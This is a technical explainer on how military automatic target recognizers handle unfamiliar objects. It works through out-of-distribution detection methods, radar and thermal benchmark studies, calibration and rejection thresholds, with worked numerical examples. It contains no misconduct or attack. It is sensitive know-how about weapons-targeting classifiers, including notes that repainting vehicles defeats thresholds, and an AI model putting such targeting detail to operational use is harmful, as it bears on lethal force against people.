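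The cause of the drop is also uncertain, because the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, in what the article calls a "subtle tweak". The angle alone could explain much of the drop, since a steeper view cut accuracy by more than half in the ATRNet-STAR radar tests. Later retellings have made the test sound more realistic than it was. Air Force Times wrote in 2026 that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", although Simpson had described a trial of experimental software.

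Simpson blamed the training data and said the result was "not the algorithm's fault". This is a reasonable explanation for the low accuracy, since the training data apparently included no missiles viewed from above. It is less convincing for the high confidence, because ordinary training does not teach a classifier to lower its score for an unfamiliar view. Adding overhead images would probably have fixed this failure, but the program could have been just as confident the next time the view changed.

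### How scenery becomes evidence

Suppose a recognizer has to decide whether a patch of an image shows a tank or something else, and its training data come from a desert war. In these invented data, tank images and other images are equally common, and sand is in the background of 90% of the tank images and 30% of the others. Sand is then real evidence for a tank, because an image with sand is three times (0.9 ÷ 0.3) as likely to show a tank as something else. An image without sand is seven times (0.7 ÷ 0.1) as likely to show something else as a tank.

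Now the recognizer is given an image of a vehicle whose shape alone makes a tank six times as likely as anything else. If shape and background are independent clues, the odds of a tank on sand are 6 × 3, or 18 to 1, which is a probability of 95%. In a green field, the odds are 6 ÷ 7, a probability of 46%, so the recognizer would narrowly classify the tank as something else.

Training pushes a neural network towards the probabilities that best fit its examples, although the network does not carry out this calculation explicitly. Using the sand improves its results on the training images and on any test images from the same desert. The error appears only where sand and tanks are no longer linked. If the training data had shown sand as often behind other objects as behind tanks, the background would have had no effect, and the probability would have been 6 ÷ 7, or 86%, in both places.

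A network can rely on background clues less obvious than sand. Shaya's network identified most MSTAR vehicles from the surrounding grass alone. A network could also identify a vehicle from objects that regularly appear near it, such as tents or fuel trucks.

Lost background clues may also explain part of the steep drop in accuracy when the ATRNet-STAR vehicles stood in new scenes. But the vehicles' appearance had changed too, because trees and buildings can block or add radar echoes. Inserting the same object into different scenes, as Van der Burg and colleagues did with their camouflaged person, separates the two effects much better. An inserted object, though, lacks the shadows, mud and snow that a real scene would add.

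### Maven in the Philippines and in Ukraine

Project Maven began in 2017 with software that searched drone videos for objects, and much of its early training footage came from the Middle East. Manson, who has written a book about the program, told The Wire China that the algorithms eventually became good enough in desert conditions. When the military used them in the Philippines, accuracy fell to 30% or lower. The background there was mostly green, but the objects were different too, so the change from sand to green can explain only part of the drop.

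The same thing happened after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, when the algorithms could not recognize tanks, or objects in snow. Snow changes the background and can cover the parts of a vehicle that a recognizer uses. US officers gathered more satellite images, including images of the long line of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv, and had contractors retrain the software. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says some of this retraining happened overnight. Detection scores that had dropped to between 10% and 30% began to recover, but Manson told The Wire China that this took time, which an army may not have in the first days of a war.

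The best-known figures for Maven come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to the Kyiv Independent's summary at the time, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and its rate dropped to 30% in snow. Air Force Times repeated the figures in 2026, but it applied the 60% to objects in general rather than tanks and gave a rate below 30% for bad weather and poor visibility as a whole.

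These summaries do not include the number of images, the type of sensor, or the soldiers' accuracy in snow. Soldiers presumably also find snow-covered tanks harder to identify, so their 84% should not be compared with the software's 30% in winter. The figures are more than two years old, and contractors may have retrained the software many times since.

Manson's 2026 interviews contain no newer accuracy rate for snow, but they include a more recent account of ships. In 2023 the US military began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels, and it later showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could recognize a Chinese destroyer. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy was still lower than anyone would want, despite the enormous amount of data. On a drone boat with a single camera, one drop of sea spray on the lens can disrupt tracking.

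## Methods for flagging unknown objects, and their results on military images

Collecting more images, as the US military did for Chinese ships, helps only with objects that someone thought to include. For other objects, a recognizer needs a way to detect that an object may not belong to any class on its list. Most methods compute a score for each image and label the object "unknown" if the score falls below a rejection threshold. Some compute the score from an ordinary classifier's outputs or features, while others need extra training.

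### Scores from the logits

The simplest method uses the number the classifier already produces, its largest softmax probability. If *z*ₖ is the logit of class *k*, then

softmax score = largest value, over all classes *k*, of e^(*z*ₖ) ÷ (sum of e^(*z*ⱼ) over all classes *j*)

The *maximum logit* method skips softmax's comparison between classes and uses the largest *z*ₖ itself. The *energy score* combines the evidence for all the classes:

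energy score = *T* × ln(sum of e^(*z*ⱼ ÷ *T*) over all classes *j*)

*T* is a setting called temperature, often 1. Many papers put a minus sign in front of the energy score, so that low energy means a familiar object. Without the minus sign, a high score means "familiar" for all three methods. The table applies the methods to the invented network with three classes (tank, truck and carrier).

| Image | Logits | Softmax score | Maximum logit | Energy score |
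|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army truck | 0, 4, 0.5 | 0.95 | 4 | 4.05 |
| Image with weak evidence for every class | −5, −1, −4.5 | 0.95 | −1 | −0.95 |
| Army truck half hidden by a hedge | 0, 2, 0.25 | 0.76 | 2 | 2.27 |
| Truck with a small turret | 2, 3, 1 | 0.67 | 3 | 3.41 |
| Milk tanker | 0, 4, 0.5 | 0.95 | 4 | 4.05 |

Maximum logit and energy both flag the image with weak evidence, which softmax misses. They do worse than softmax on the truck with a small turret, an unknown vehicle that resembles two known classes. Softmax correctly ranks it below the half-hidden army truck, but the other two methods rank it above. None of the three methods flags the milk tanker, because its logits are identical to the army truck's.

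Li and colleagues note that the plain softmax score remains competitive with much newer methods, even on carefully designed tests. They also found that all logit-based scores mix uncertainty about which known class to name with uncertainty about whether an object is new. If a photo contains several known objects, the score can drop because the classifier is unsure which one to name. The scores distinguished such photos from photos of unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A cut-out that shows a tank parked against a truck could cause the same problem.

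### Distance from the training images

Distance methods use the features directly, including those that barely affect the logits. The best-known one is based on the *Mahalanobis distance*. Engineers run the training images through the encoder and calculate the average feature list *μ*_c for each class *c*. They also calculate a covariance matrix *Σ*, which records how much each feature varies within a class and which features vary together. For a new image with feature list *f*,

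Mahalanobis score = −(smallest value, over all classes *c*, of (*f* − *μ*_c) *Σ*⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*_c)ᵀ)

If the features vary independently, this amounts to dividing each feature's deviation from the class average by its usual spread, squaring the results and adding them up.

Suppose the invented network has a fifth feature that responds to launcher tubes but has weights near zero. On known trucks it averages 0, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The cab and wheel features each average 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A rocket launcher on a truck chassis has a tube feature of 1, so its squared distance from the truck class is (1 ÷ 0.2)², or 25. The half-hidden army truck has cab and wheel features of 1 instead of 2, so its squared distance is (1 ÷ 0.5)² + (1 ÷ 0.5)², or 8. A threshold between 8 and 25 rejects the launcher and keeps the truck, which no threshold on the logits can do.

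This advantage shrinks in a network with hundreds of features. With 512 independent features that follow a bell curve, a known truck has a squared distance of about 512, and chance moves that figure up or down by about 32, so the launcher's extra 25 falls within the ordinary variation. Li and colleagues measured this effect in networks trained on 1,000 object classes. When they kept only the combinations of features that best separated the known images from a particular set of unknowns, AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But the selection that worked best for one set worsened detection of other sets, and the user of a fielded recognizer does not have the unknowns in advance.

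Distance-based scores also fail if the encoder never learned the relevant feature. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, a task that does not require telling cats from dogs. The Mahalanobis score then separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.54, barely better than guessing.

A *nearest-neighbour* detector measures the distance to the closest training images instead of to class averages. This helps when a class does not form one compact cluster, for example because trucks look quite different from the front and the side.

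*OpenMax* combines distances with logits. During setup, it measures how far the logits of correctly classified training images lie from their class average and fits a curve to the largest distances. For a new image, the curve gives a probability *w* that the image is too far from the average to belong to the class. In a simplified version, OpenMax moves the fraction *w* of the top logit to a new class called "unknown" and then applies softmax. The truck with a small turret has logits of 2, 3 and 1, compared with the usual 0, 4 and 0.5. If *w* is 0.9, the "truck" logit falls to 0.3 and the "unknown" logit is 2.7. Softmax then gives "unknown" a probability of 0.56, ahead of "tank" with 0.28. OpenMax still classifies the milk tanker as a truck, because its logits match those of a typical truck.

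### Extra checks and extra training images

Safaei and colleagues add a yes-or-no check for each known class. The classifier picks a class as usual, say "truck", and the truck check then estimates the probability that the object is a truck. If that probability is below 0.9, the system labels the object "unknown". The checks' probabilities don't have to add up to one, so they can all be low at once.

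Each check has far more negative examples than positive ones, which could bias it towards "no". Safaei and colleagues therefore use each training image to update only two checks, the one for the image's own class and the wrong-class check that comes closest to accepting it. But all the negative examples are known vehicles, so the truck check may still accept a milk tanker.

*Simultaneous Classification of Objects with Unknown Rejection (SCOUR) Using Infra-Red Sensor Imagery* (Cuellar, Brignac and colleagues, 2025) describes another approach, which leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a second network. The second network trains on the same images of known vehicles, but its target output is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Training penalizes an output above 1 as much as one below 1 by the same amount, so it does not keep pushing the outputs up as it does with an ordinary classifier's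 logits. The software rescales each output by its average and spread for that class, multiplies it by the classifier's probability and compares the result with a threshold.

*Outlier exposure* adds images of other things to the training set. The network should respond to them by giving every known class the same probability. The training penalty is

penalty = average of CE(output, correct label) over known images + *λ* × average of CE(output, equal probabilities) over outlier images

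CE is the cross-entropy, and *λ* sets how much weight the outliers get. Suppose an outlier photo of a milk tanker produces the same probabilities as the truck: 0.017, 0.954 and 0.029. The cross-entropy is then 2.55. Its minimum is 1.10, reached when each probability is one third, so training pushes the network towards equal probabilities for outliers.

The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed a radar variant of outlier exposure called *adversarial outlier exposure*. *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes it as designed jointly for accuracy and detection of unknowns. In this setting, "adversarial" usually means that the training program slightly alters each outlier image to raise the network's confidence, then trains the network to keep its confidence low on the altered image too.

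Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure improved detection of most kinds of unknown class in small photos, but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on known classes whose appearance had changed. A military recognizer trained this way might reject more milk tankers but also fail to recognize more striped army trucks.

### Two studies of the same Army images

The US Army has released thermal and visible-light images of military and civilian vehicles for developing target recognizers. Researchers call the collection DSIAC, after its distributor, the Defense Systems Information Analysis Center. Safaei et al. and Cuellar et al. both tested methods on these images by keeping some classes out of training, but got very different results.

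| | Safaei and colleagues | Cuellar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Thermal and visible | Thermal only |
| Vehicle classes | 8 | 11 |
| Known and unknown classes | 5 and 3, chosen at random three times | 7 and 4, fixed |
| Image size in pixels | 224 × 224 | 32 × 32 |
| Network | ResNet-18 | Classifier32, a small network; also ResNet-18 |
| AUROC of softmax-based method, thermal | 0.920 | 0.796 |
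| AUROC of the study's own method, thermal | 0.929 | 0.897 with Classifier32, 0.822 with ResNet-18 |

In the study by Safaei and colleagues, the new method raised AUROC only slightly on images from all distances combined, from 0.947 to 0.949 for visible light and from 0.920 to 0.929 for thermal. The standard deviations over repeated runs were between 0.009 and 0.023, so these gains could easily be due to chance.

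The gain was larger when Safaei and colleagues counted "unknown" as a sixth class and measured accuracy. Accuracy rose from 81.1% with plain softmax to 86.3% for visible light, and from 78.1% to 86.4% for thermal. These figures are less impressive than they look, because a system that named every known vehicle correctly and never answered "unknown" would score 63% if the eight classes had equally many images. Accuracy, unlike AUROC, also depends on each method's threshold. Safaei and colleagues give the threshold only for their own method, so some of the gain may come from a better threshold rather than a better score.

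Distance affected the results at least as much as the choice of method. For softmax on thermal images, AUROC fell from 0.943 at one kilometre to 0.861 at three. The thermal camera's view is 3.4 degrees wide and 640 pixels across, so a vehicle seven metres long covers about 75 pixels at one kilometre and 25 at three. Cuellar and colleagues shrank the images to 32 pixels, which discards a lot of detail from the close images but little from the distant ones.

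Cuellar and colleagues compared their second network with three earlier methods. "Good Classifier" uses the softmax score of a carefully trained classifier. CAC trains a network to cluster each class tightly around a fixed point and measures how far a new image falls from those points. ARPL+CS gives each class a "reciprocal point", which represents everything outside that class, and also trains on artificial images meant to confuse the network. The table shows AUROC for three ways of dividing the same vehicles.

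| Known classes | ARPL+CS | CAC | Good Classifier | Second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First seven in the list | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Tracked vehicles | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Wheeled vehicles | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

The second network scored highest every time, 0.07 to 0.12 above the best earlier method. But its score changed by 0.11, and Good Classifier's by 0.27, depending on how Cuellar and colleagues divided the vehicles. Good Classifier would seem almost useless in a test of only the tracked vehicles, but would rank a close second in a test of only the wheeled ones.

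A network trained only on tracked vehicles has trouble rejecting wheeled ones. All of its known classes have tracks, so tracks do not help tell them apart, and training does little to produce a feature for tracks or wheels. In the smallest images, the wheels may also cover only a few pixels.

Cuellar and colleagues' results do not follow the earlier finding on which Good Classifier is based, that networks better at naming known classes also tend to be better at rejecting unknown ones. Replacing Classifier32 with ResNet-18 raised accuracy on the known vehicles from 82.9% to 83.8% but lowered AUROC from 0.90 to 0.82. The same happened on CIFAR-10, the set of small everyday photos. Their CIFAR-10 results for the three earlier methods need checking, because each method's accuracy and AUROC have identical digits (78.13% and 0.7813 for ARPL+CS, for example), which is probably a copying error.

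The softmax-based scores on thermal images differ by 0.12 between the two studies, far more than the 0.009 that Safaei and colleagues gained from their new method. The studies differ in classes, image size and training, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered most. A method's AUROC in one study is therefore a poor guide to its rank in another. Both studies also cropped the images around vehicles whose positions were known, so neither score accounts for vehicles that a detector would have missed.

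### Held-out radar vehicles

A recognizer often has to learn to identify a new enemy vehicle from a few images. Inkawhich (2023) studied this problem at AFRL in *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition*. "Few-shot" means that the classifier gets only a few labelled images per class, in this paper between one and 25.

Inkawhich first trained an encoder on about 100,000 unlabelled radar images. About 90% of them contained ships, and none showed the MSTAR vehicles. A small classifier then learned seven randomly chosen MSTAR classes from the encoder's features, and the other three served as unknowns. Inkawhich averaged the results over 250 such runs. Outlier exposure reused the ship images, so it required no new data. The table shows AUROC with 25 labelled images per class.

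| Unknown images | Ordinary training | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Three held-out MSTAR vehicles | 0.817 | 0.840 |
| Simulated vehicles on roads | 0.683 | 0.973 |
| Simulated vehicles on grass | 0.525 | 0.872 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.222 | 0.958 |
| Random noise | 0.213 | 0.995 |

With outlier exposure, the held-out vehicles were the hardest unknowns to detect, and the only ones for which the number of labelled images made much difference. With one labelled image per class, their AUROC was 0.56, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. A recognizer given only a few labelled images of each target is therefore poor at flagging other vehicles.

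With ordinary training, the AUROC was 0.213, meaning that in about four out of five pairs the classifier was more confident about random noise than about a real image of a known vehicle. Inkawhich calls this surprising and does not settle on a cause, although Hein and colleagues had already found very high confidence on noise in networks trained on ordinary photos.

The difference between the two training methods depends greatly on the choice of unknowns. Averaged over all the unknowns, including another set of simulated vehicles that the table omits, the AUROC is 0.51 for ordinary training and 0.93 with outlier exposure. For the held-out vehicles alone, the difference is only 0.02. A military user is much more likely to meet an unfamiliar vehicle than a handwritten digit, so the smaller difference is the more relevant one.

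Inkawhich also scored known vehicles seen from a steeper depression angle, 30 degrees instead of about 15. These scores were low and largely overlapped with those of the held-out vehicles. A threshold strict enough to reject the held-out vehicles would also reject most of the known ones at the new angle. Inkawhich concludes that this design cannot both reliably reject unknown vehicles and recognize known ones under changed conditions.

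### Combining 25 networks

Combining several networks is a common way to make scores more reliable. Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025) tested this approach in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, a study from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and AFRL. They extended SAMPLE, the collection of paired real and synthetic radar images, with more MSTAR vehicles and used ten vehicles as targets. Three others were *in-library* confusers, which the networks were trained to reject. The remaining vehicles were *out-of-library* confusers, which appeared only in the test.

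The score in this study is the length of an image's feature vector (the square root of the sum of the squared features). Training pushes this length towards zero for confusers and to at least 50 for targets. An unfamiliar vehicle should get a low score because it activates few of the features that targets activate, much as Dietterich and Guyer's account would suggest.

Flynn and colleagues trained 25 networks on the same images from different random starting points and averaged their outputs. They did this with only synthetic training images and also with various numbers of real ones added.

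| | One network, no real images | 25 networks, no real images | One network, 250 real images | 25 networks, 250 real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, targets against out-of-library confusers | 0.823 | 0.797 | 0.912 | 0.952 |
| Accuracy on targets alone | 43% | 35% | 86% | 92% |
| Accuracy with confusers counted as an extra class | 41% | 32% | 71% | 74% |

Combining networks improved every measure with 250 real images but worsened every measure with none, although Flynn and colleagues write that it improved AUROC for every amount of real data. Averaging removes errors that differ between networks, but not errors that all the networks learned from the synthetic images. Each baseline figure comes from a single network, so part of the drop without real images may be due to chance.

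Adding the 250 real images to one network raised AUROC by 0.089, and combining it with the 24 extra networks added a further 0.040. Even the best version's accuracy fell from 92% to 74% when the test included confusers. Many of the errors were confusers that the system accepted and assigned to two of the ten targets.

### Near and far unknowns

Researchers call an unknown *near* if it resembles the known classes and *far* if it doesn't. For a recognizer of army trucks, a milk tanker is near and a hovercraft is far. Far unknowns are usually easier to flag because they lack most of the features of known objects, so even a crude score can separate them. A near unknown may differ from a known class in a single feature, and the score has to detect that difference despite the normal variation among known objects.

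The radar results for ordinary training show that the rule has exceptions. Li and colleagues found another in photos of textures, which contain no object and so should be far from any object class. Logit-based scores did no better than chance on the striped textures, perhaps because several known objects have stripes. An unknown's distance from the known classes therefore depends on the network's features, and a person's impression of that distance is only a rough guide.

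*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) shows how hard near unknowns can be to detect. It tested combinations of eight networks and 21 detection methods on 655 photos from ImageNet's validation set that belong to none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Labelling errors had put them in the set, so many presumably look a lot like a known class. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known images, every combination also accepted at least 51% of the unknown ones.

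In the same benchmark, a method that compares images with text accepted only 6% of the unknowns when the researchers gave it the names of the unknown classes. This suggests that the features already contained most of the information needed to reject the photos, but the detectors did not have information about which other objects to expect. A military user might supply some of that information for a particular road by listing tankers, buses and tractors, but could not list a vehicle that nobody has reported yet.

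### What theory rules out

Every detector relies on an assumption about the unknowns, such as that they lie far from the training images or resemble the outliers used in training. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that no method can work without such an assumption.

They call detection *learnable* if some training method gets as close as desired to the best possible result as the number of training images grows. The same method must work for every combination of known and unknown classes under consideration, while training only on the known ones. If these combinations are unrestricted, detection is not learnable. One reason is that known and unknown classes can overlap, as when an image shows only the chassis that two vehicles share.

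Detection can still be impossible even when no image could show both a known and an unknown object. Suppose a detector measures only a vehicle's length, and the training trucks are 6.1, 6.4 and 6.9 metres long. In one world, army trucks can also be 6.6 metres long. In another, every vehicle of that length is a milk tanker. The training data are identical in both worlds, so the detector gives the same answer for a 6.6-metre vehicle, which is wrong in one of them. Adding more training trucks makes the gaps between known lengths smaller but never closes them all.

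Fang and colleagues conclude that "we should not expect a universally working OOD detection algorithm" and that different situations need different methods. According to *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for predicting material properties, image research has also converged on the finding that no detector is best everywhere, because the detectors' ranking changes with the dataset, the encoder and the type of change.

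The theory also gives a positive result for far unknowns. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) assumes that every unknown object lies more than some fixed distance from every known one. Under this assumption, a detector can simply accept anything within that distance of a training example and reject the rest. In the truck example, if the distance is 0.2 metres, this rule accepts a 6.5-metre vehicle because one of the training trucks measures 6.4 metres. The rule never accepts an unknown, and it wrongly rejects fewer known trucks as the training set grows.

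This guarantee doesn't specify how many training images are enough unless the known objects occupy a region of limited size. Even then, covering the region closely could take an impossibly large number of images when each image has thousands of pixels. The guarantee also depends on an assumption that rules out the most troublesome vehicles, such as a rocket launcher on a familiar truck chassis. Still, Garov and Chaudhuri think real data may have helpful properties of this sort, which would explain why detectors often work better than one would expect from the worst-case theorems.

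### Unknown objects and wrong answers

Li and colleagues object to detecting unknown objects with scores from a classifier trained only on known classes. A user wants to know whether an image comes from a different source than the training data. Logit-based scores instead measure how unsure the classifier is about which known class to choose, and distance-based scores measure how unusual the image's features are. Both often correlate with unfamiliarity, but they don't measure it directly. Li and colleagues argue that a better formula cannot fix this, because the network may never have learned the features that distinguish unknown classes from known ones. Combining logits with distances, or combining several networks, doesn't supply the missing information either.

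*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) argues that some poor results come from faulty tests, a point it presents as complementary to this criticism. One widely used benchmark included a class the network had trained on among its unknowns. Correcting this raised AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper also found that detectors do not extract all the information that features contain, which supports Li and colleagues. A low score may therefore reflect a bad benchmark as well as a bad detector, and testers need to rule out a benchmark fault first.

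Even with a perfect detector of unfamiliar images, a commander could not tell from a flag alone whether the recognizer's answer is right. If the object belongs to an unknown class, every name on the recognizer's list is wrong. But a known vehicle in new conditions may also look unfamiliar, and the recognizer may still name it correctly.

In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), from a US Navy research centre, AFRL and the company Dynetics, measured how much the two questions can differ. They trained 50 networks on synthetic radar images of ten military vehicles, adding heavy random noise to make the networks less sensitive to small details. For four of the networks, they used a nearest-neighbour detector to flag unfamiliar images, with a threshold set to flag about 1% of images like those in training.

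| Test images | Share flagged as unfamiliar | Share classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, with noise as in training | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| Synthetic, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, similar viewing angle | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, steeper viewing angle (two vehicles) | 82–96% | 26–81% |

The detector worked, since it flagged every photo of a household object and every image of pure noise. But it also flagged about half to nine tenths of the noise-free images, although the networks classified almost all of them correctly. It flagged far fewer of the real images, on which the networks made more mistakes. The network with the most flags at the steep angle was also the most accurate there. Rainey and colleagues conclude that this kind of detection is not a good substitute for measuring whether a classifier works.

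The flags also had some value on real images. At the similar viewing angle, the four networks classified 76–92% of the unflagged images correctly but only 52–78% of the flagged ones. An analyst who checked only the flagged images would have caught some of the mistakes but missed 44–77% of them, depending on the network, because the detector had passed those images as familiar.

Researchers outside the military have drawn a similar distinction. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) notes that methods tuned to find unknown classes are generally worse at predicting a classifier's mistakes. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) argues that testers should judge both abilities together, on a mixture of known and unknown objects, because a system in use must handle both.

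Suppose a recognizer receives 100 images, 25 of which show unknown vehicles. It identifies 60 of the 75 known vehicles correctly and 15 wrongly. A perfect detector of unknown classes would have an AUROC of 1 and remove all 25 unknowns, but 15 of the remaining 75 answers (20%) would still be wrong.

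## Turning a confidence score into a decision

A commander who reads "ZIL-131, 0.90" on a screen must decide whether 0.90 is high enough to act on. That depends on how often answers with that score are right and on what happens to the objects that score lower. Richards, in *Confidence Assessment for Automatic Target Recognition*, calls confidence assessment an "often-neglected function" of target recognizers. It is neglected partly because few people have considered carefully what the number should mean.

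### Measuring calibration

Testers measure calibration by grouping answers with similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are correct. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), the average gap between the two, weighted by group size. The table shows an invented test with 100 answers.

| Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
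|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.95 | 45 (90%) | 0.05 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 18 (60%) | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 11 (55%) | 0 |

ECE = 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.07

In the Air Force missile test, the corresponding gap was about 0.65.

A low ECE does not make the scores useful. In the example, 74 of the 100 answers are correct, so a recognizer that attached 0.74 to every answer would have an ECE of 0, but its scores would not help anyone choose which answers to check. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) warns of this problem. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure calibration. Halving every score would ruin the calibration but leave the AUROC unchanged, so testers need both measures.

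### Temperature scaling

*Temperature scaling* is the most widely used repair, according to *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026). The method divides all the logits by a single number *T* before the softmax step. The invented network gives the army truck logits of 0, 4 and 0.5. With *T* = 2 these become 0, 2 and 0.25, and the probability of "truck" falls from 0.95 to 0.76. The order of the classes stays the same, so the recognizer still labels each object as it did before.

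Engineers choose *T* by searching for the value that gives the lowest average cross-entropy on labelled images kept out of training. If answers with a score of 0.95 were right only about three quarters of the time on those images, *T* would be about 2.

In 2017, Guo and colleagues showed that modern networks are often overconfident and that temperature scaling corrects this on data similar to the training data, as *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) recounts. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues found that such corrections fall short once the data change, while combinations of several networks stay better calibrated.

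The milk tanker, for example, produces the same logits as the army truck, so with *T* = 2 the recognizer calls it a truck with a confidence of 0.76. This confidence is lower than before, but every such answer is wrong. No single value of *T* gives the right confidence for both vehicles, and engineers who fitted *T* to images of known vehicles had no information about tankers.

### Calibration on new data

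Lehmann and colleagues tested this on satellite and aerial images. They fitted *T* on clear images for 16 pretrained networks, then covered the test images with simulated cloud. At the middle of five cloud levels, networks pretrained on overhead images had an average ECE of 0.400 without temperature scaling and 0.403 with it. For networks pretrained mostly on ordinary photos, the average rose from 0.241 to 0.251 with scaling. On clear images, the average for all 16 networks was about 0.04.

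Combining networks helped somewhat at that cloud level, but it made one model's calibration worse under the heaviest cloud. Another kind of classifier roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images. Discarding the least confident 10% of answers improved accuracy on clear images, but the gain shrank towards zero as the cloud thickened. In thick cloud, the scores were too high overall and no longer indicated which answers to distrust.

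In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with chest X-rays. They trained two networks on one hospital system's images and tested them on another's. The networks were slightly underconfident on the first system's images, so the fitted values of *T* were below 1, which raises confidence. On the second system's images, these values raised average confidence in wrong answers for all four combinations of network and disease, in one case from 0.72 to 0.76, while ECE barely changed.

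The rise occurred because a *T* below 1 raises confidence in every answer, right or wrong. It is more worrying that the repair looked sensible on the original data. The repair was also based on only 202 images, and many military programs would struggle to collect even that many of a rare enemy vehicle.

Newer recalibration methods may hold up better when inputs change. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) adjusts *T* according to where an answer's confidence ranks among other answers, and reports lower ECE even under severe changes. The method works as long as the change roughly preserves the order of the scores. Haze that lowers all scores together might meet that condition, but a milk tanker does not, because its confidence score ranks near the top.

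### Setting a rejection threshold

Engineers can set a rejection threshold without any images of unknown objects. To keep 95% of known vehicles, they might score 200 images of those vehicles that weren't used in training, sort the scores and place the threshold just above the tenth lowest. This doesn't control how many unknown objects pass. They can instead choose a threshold that gives a set false-alarm rate, but they then need images of non-targets, and the rate holds only for similar non-targets.

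Zelnio, Ross and Bryant (2005), in *A demonstration of the confuser and likelihood modeling benefits for target detection*, compared a recognizer with and without added models of confusers and likelihoods. They measured how much each choice hurt performance on radar images of out-of-library confusers.

| What the tester fixes | What results | Without the added models | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
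| False-alarm rate of 10% | Detection rate | 40% | 65% |
| Detection rate of 90% | False-alarm rate | 50% | 35% |

Even the improved version misses a third of the targets or accepts a third of the confusers.

A strict threshold can reject most images of unknown vehicles but also many images of known ones, as happened with Sandia's template-based radar identifier. Richards (2020), in *Multinomial Pattern Matching*, built templates for four vehicles from simulated images and adjusted them with ten real images of each. The identifier rejected 90.8% of images of the ZSU-23 anti-aircraft gun, for which it had no template. But it named a vehicle in only 51.6% of the images of the four targets, and 89.1% of those names were correct, so it correctly identified fewer than half of the target images. Richards writes that military users will accept a low detection rate to get few false alarms, whereas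 commercial users tend to prefer the reverse.

### Real targets that look unfamiliar

A threshold set on familiar images can reject real targets as well as unknown objects, because both can match the target class less well than those images do. In *Open Set Recognition of Aircraft in Aerial Imagery using Synthetic Template Models*, Bapst, Tran and colleagues (2017) trained recognizers for two military aircraft, the C-130 and the P-3, on computer-generated images and tested them on real overhead photos. With one of their methods, real C-130s matched the C-130 template better than other aircraft did, so a threshold could separate them. But the real C-130s matched it much less well than the synthetic images had, so a threshold based only on the synthetic images would probably have rejected most of them. The researchers needed some real photos of the target to know where to set the threshold.

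Repainted trucks cause the same problem after fielding. Suppose a threshold keeps 95% of plain army trucks but only 30% of striped ones. If the enemy repaints half its trucks, the detection rate falls to 62.5%. The recognizer's display would not show this drop, because a rejected striped truck and a milk tanker both appear as "unknown".

A policy of never attacking unfamiliar objects gives the enemy an incentive to make its vehicles look unfamiliar. The policy may still be right on a road full of civilians, but the system will miss more targets as the enemy adapts.

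### The ratio of targets to other vehicles

A threshold's reliability can vary even when it works as designed. Suppose a threshold accepts 95% of real targets and wrongly accepts 20% of unknown non-targets. The table shows the results for three roads with 100 vehicles each.

| Targets among 100 vehicles | Targets declared | Non-targets declared | Declarations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 85.5 | 2 | 98% |
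| 10 | 9.5 | 18 | 35% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 19.8 | 5% |

The recognizer is the same on all three roads, and only the mix of vehicles has changed.

Sandia's engineers ran into this problem with their own recognizer. In a briefing on its successor, Bray and Erteza (2021), in *Next-Gen SAR ATR*, note that the old identifier "cannot calculate confidence correctly unless know target to confuser ratio". The old system is obsolete, but the limitation follows from probability theory and applies to any recognizer:

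odds that a declared object is a target = (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate) × (targets ÷ non-targets)

In the example, the first factor is 0.95 ÷ 0.20, or 4.75, and depends on the recognizer and the kind of non-target. The second factor is the ratio of targets to other vehicles on the road. With 10 targets and 90 other vehicles, the odds are 4.75 × 10 ÷ 90, or about 0.53 to 1, which corresponds to the 35% in the table.

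A learned recognizer takes its ratio of targets to other vehicles from the training data, usually without anyone having chosen it for that purpose. If half the training images showed targets, a well-calibrated score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1 that a vehicle is a target on a road where half the vehicles are targets. If only one vehicle in ten is a target, the same image should get odds of 19 to 9, or a confidence of 68%. If one in a hundred is a target, the confidence should be 16%. A classifier whose list contains only military vehicles is an extreme case, because its training data imply that no other vehicles exist.

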